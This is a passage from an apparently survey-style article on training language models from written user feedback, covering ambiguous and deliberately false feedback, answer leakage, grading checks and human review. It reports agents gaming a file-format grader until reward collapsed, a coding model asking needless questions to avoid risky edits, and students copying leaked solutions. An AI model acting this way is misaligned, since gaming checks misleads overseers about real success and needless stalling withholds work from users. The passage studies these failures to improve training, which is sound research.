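If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the remark is clear in conversation but ambiguous as training data. It could mean that this user is vegan, that tonight's guests are, or that pasta recipes should be vegan in general. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use this example to explain why they filtered their real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications and lacked the expertise to assess another 6.7%.

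Instructions can also be ambiguous about the level of detail. Tayal and colleagues observe that an instruction may refer to a long activity such as making coffee, a step such as going to the kitchen, or a single movement such as closing the gripper. A robot that picks the wrong level may do something that fits the words but not the user's intention.

Ambiguity can also distort the scores used in training. In one of Tan and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to check whether a program matched the design in a research paper. A model wrote a grading guide from the task description alone and treated a match as the correct result, so an agent could lose marks for accurately reporting a mismatch. The guide's ranking of seven attempts had a correlation of −0.50 with the true scores, meaning that better attempts tended to rank lower. After the model read a user's comment on an earlier attempt, it wrote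 a new guide that allowed for either result, and the correlation rose to 0.92. The researchers selected this single case as an illustration.

Few studies measure ambiguity by itself. Jiang and colleagues counted ambiguous, incorrect and incomplete feedback together. None of the experiments described here measured the damage from misreadings by training one model on ambiguous remarks and another on clarified versions.

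### False feedback during training

Tan and colleagues corrupted the comments during training. Their agent attempts an office or research task once and receives one score and one comment from a simulated user. It then makes seven more attempts in copies of the original workspace. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback, and writes a grading guide. Another frozen copy uses the guide to score the seven attempts without seeing the feedback. A GRPO-style update then trains the agent on these scores.

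The researchers replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the comments with deliberately misleading ones over 320 research tasks. The untrained agent scored 21.30 on separate test tasks. After training with 80% of the comments misleading, it scored 28.95, close to the 28.23 it scored when the grading guides were written without any user feedback. With accurate feedback, it scored 32.56 after 300 tasks. The false comments therefore seem to have removed most of the benefit of feedback without doing much further harm.

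The test was also mild in that the user's numerical scores stayed accurate and only the comments were false. A hostile user could falsify both, and Hillel and colleagues have shown that one user's ratings can change a model for everyone.

Reading the original task kept false comments from affecting some grading guides, but not all. One false comment called for replacing a required spreadsheet file with a written report and changing a figure from 7.8% to 12.5%. The guide included neither change. In another task, the highest average should have ranked first, but a false comment reversed the order, and one of the guide's criteria used the reversed order.

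*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found that replacing the correct solutions in the teacher's input with unrelated ones can also reduce accuracy. Adhinarta and colleagues had found almost no difference in a similar comparison, so the effect probably depends on the model and the training method.

### Messages that give away the answer

A model that sees the answer may repeat it without learning how to find it. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* gave models worked solutions to problems they had failed to solve in 12 attempts. This produced many more correct responses, but 33.3% of the confirmed improvements closely copied the solution, and only 45.7% contained a complete argument of their own.

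In these tests the solution was still in the prompt, but other experiments show that models can also learn the habit during training. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) trained students to match a teacher that could see hidden solutions. When the students later worked alone, they sometimes wrote phrases such as "the given solution", although nobody had given them one.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* found a less visible form of the problem in a task that required arithmetic in base 9. When the self-teacher was given a full worked response, the trained student wrote between 7% and 100% of its calculations in base 9, depending on how quickly the self-teacher's weights followed the student's. That share was below 4% when the self-teacher was given only the final answer.

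The clearest comparison comes from *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, whose method has a larger model list the errors in a student's solution. The student rewrites the solution from the last error onwards, and training teaches it to produce the rewrite without the critique. With both the critique and the correct answer in the feedback, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged about 54.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation. The researchers then changed the feedback:

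| Feedback during training | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Critique without the answer | −0.85 points |
| A generic message instead of either | −1.46 points |
| Answer without the critique | −5.90 points |

Giving only the answer as feedback worked worse than giving a message with no specific information, probably because the student learned to state answers without correcting the reasoning behind them. Each variant had only one training run, but the largest drop is much larger than the usual variation of about half a point.

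Seeing the answer sometimes does less harm than this. Robert and Qader cite a study in which a small model learning from a larger one scored 59.5 on a Chinese exam test when the larger model saw the final answer, and 63.0 when it saw no extra information. In self-distillation, giving the final answer left the model's performance about the same as before training.

Developers can mask answers in the feedback, as Jiang and colleagues did, or tell the feedback writer not to reveal them. Masking takes little effort but can miss an answer that is worded differently or follows directly from a hint. To find out whether the model has learned the task, developers need to test it on new problems without feedback and check its working as well as its answers.

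### Running the answer

Li and colleagues' training method checks whether feedback leads to a correct answer before the model learns from it. The model receives feedback only when all eight of its attempts at a problem fail. It then makes eight new attempts with the feedback in view, and a program checks them. If none is right, the model can try one more round. Its weights change only if at least one attempt succeeds, so feedback that never leads to a correct answer has no direct effect on the model.

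This check seems to limit the damage from poor explanations. With feedback from GPT-4o, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4% across the eight tests, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. With feedback from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average fell to 61.3%, about the same as GRPO. SDPO and two other feedback methods scored 57.9–58.4% with feedback from the same small model. The methods differ in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole difference. Deliberately misleading feedback is also a greater threat than feedback from a weak model.

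The method requires up to 24 attempts at a difficult problem instead of eight, plus the work of writing the feedback. Tayal and colleagues add that checks on execution need extra infrastructure, slow the system down, and work only where a program can recognise success. A program that compares final answers will also accept a correct answer that the model copied or reached through faulty reasoning.

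Tan and colleagues had to check even the format of their agents' files. Some agents wrote plain text into files with a Word extension, and the simulated user still gave partial credit for the words. The agents learned to exploit this during training, and after about 40 steps the reward collapsed. A simple program that gave zero to missing or invalid files kept training stable. It takes almost no compute, but it doesn't check whether a valid file contains the right information.

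### Asking what the user meant

The most direct way to resolve ambiguous feedback is to ask a clarifying question. An assistant could ask whether a request for a vegan recipe applies to this meal or to all future ones, and store the answer with the correction. About half of the real feedback in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data did not apply to everyone, so this question would often be useful.

None of the experiments above tested whether such questions improve training. Questions also take up the user's time, and Tan and colleagues designed their method assuming that users may move on after a single comment. A model may also learn to ask unnecessary questions, as Cursor's Composer did when asking let it avoid risky edits. A question can't expose a false belief that the user sincerely holds, and a malicious user can lie again in response.

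### Keeping an independent reward

A reward that doesn't depend on the feedback text can stop a model from following persuasive but useless advice. Agrawal and colleagues proved that matching a better-informed teacher can lower the student's reward, which is one reason to keep such a reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found another in practice, when accuracy fell substantially after its reward model received credit for good critiques even if the verdict was wrong.

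The reward also needs to remain the measure of success. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) trained agents with critiques of individual steps and randomly reversed 20% of them. On one task, the agent scored 32.33 when the critiques served as extra rewards and 65.00 when they only shifted credit between steps. The researchers conclude that unreliable critiques are better for deciding which steps deserve credit than whether the attempt succeeded.

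Tan and colleagues found that their model graded its own attempts more generously than the user did. With both kinds of score in one GRPO group, the model's higher scores raised the average. As a result, 29 of the 54 live attempts that were clearly better than average by the true scores received a negative advantage, so training would have discouraged them. The researchers therefore used the user's feedback to write the grading guide and left the user's score out of the group.

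The independent reward can be wrong as well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews how much random error training can tolerate, using the quantity

$$J = 1 - P(\text{accepts a wrong answer}) - P(\text{rejects a right answer})$$

In theory, training improves the model when $J$ is above zero, makes it drift when $J$ is zero, and makes it worse when $J$ is below zero. Reversing 30% of the rewards gives $J = 0.4$, which should only slow learning. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so the theory doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will behave.

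Consistent errors may be more dangerous than random ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong, which suggests much of their gain did not depend on the answers. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, so a developer watching only the training reward would have missed the failure.

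An independent reward requires reference answers, tests or trusted judges, which may not exist for open-ended work. It also can't detect a leaked answer if the model's final output is correct.

### Reviewing samples by hand

People can catch some failures that automated checks miss, such as a hint that contains the answer or a false diagnosis. They can also check the automated judge. Jiang and colleagues had two people label 50 errors from each task. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the human labels only 78% of the time, so the team used o4-mini instead.

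Review becomes harder as answers get longer and more specialised. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, annotators checked 110 revisions of answers with planted errors, but could not assess 16 of them because they didn't know the subject. They also could not guarantee that a revision had introduced no new mistakes. The researchers gave up on having people choose the better of two long responses because it proved too difficult.

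A small sample will often miss rare false feedback. If a fraction $r$ of the comments is false, a random sample of $n$ comments contains none of them with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

If one comment in 1,000 is false, a reviewer who reads 200 comments has about an 82% chance of seeing no false ones. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000, and would still have to recognise it as false. Rare errors can matter, since Kongsilp's shopping model stopped buying anything after training on as few as one to three bad lessons. Reviewers can improve their chances by first reading the comments behind unusually large updates, but they may still miss a false comment that causes an ordinary-looking update.
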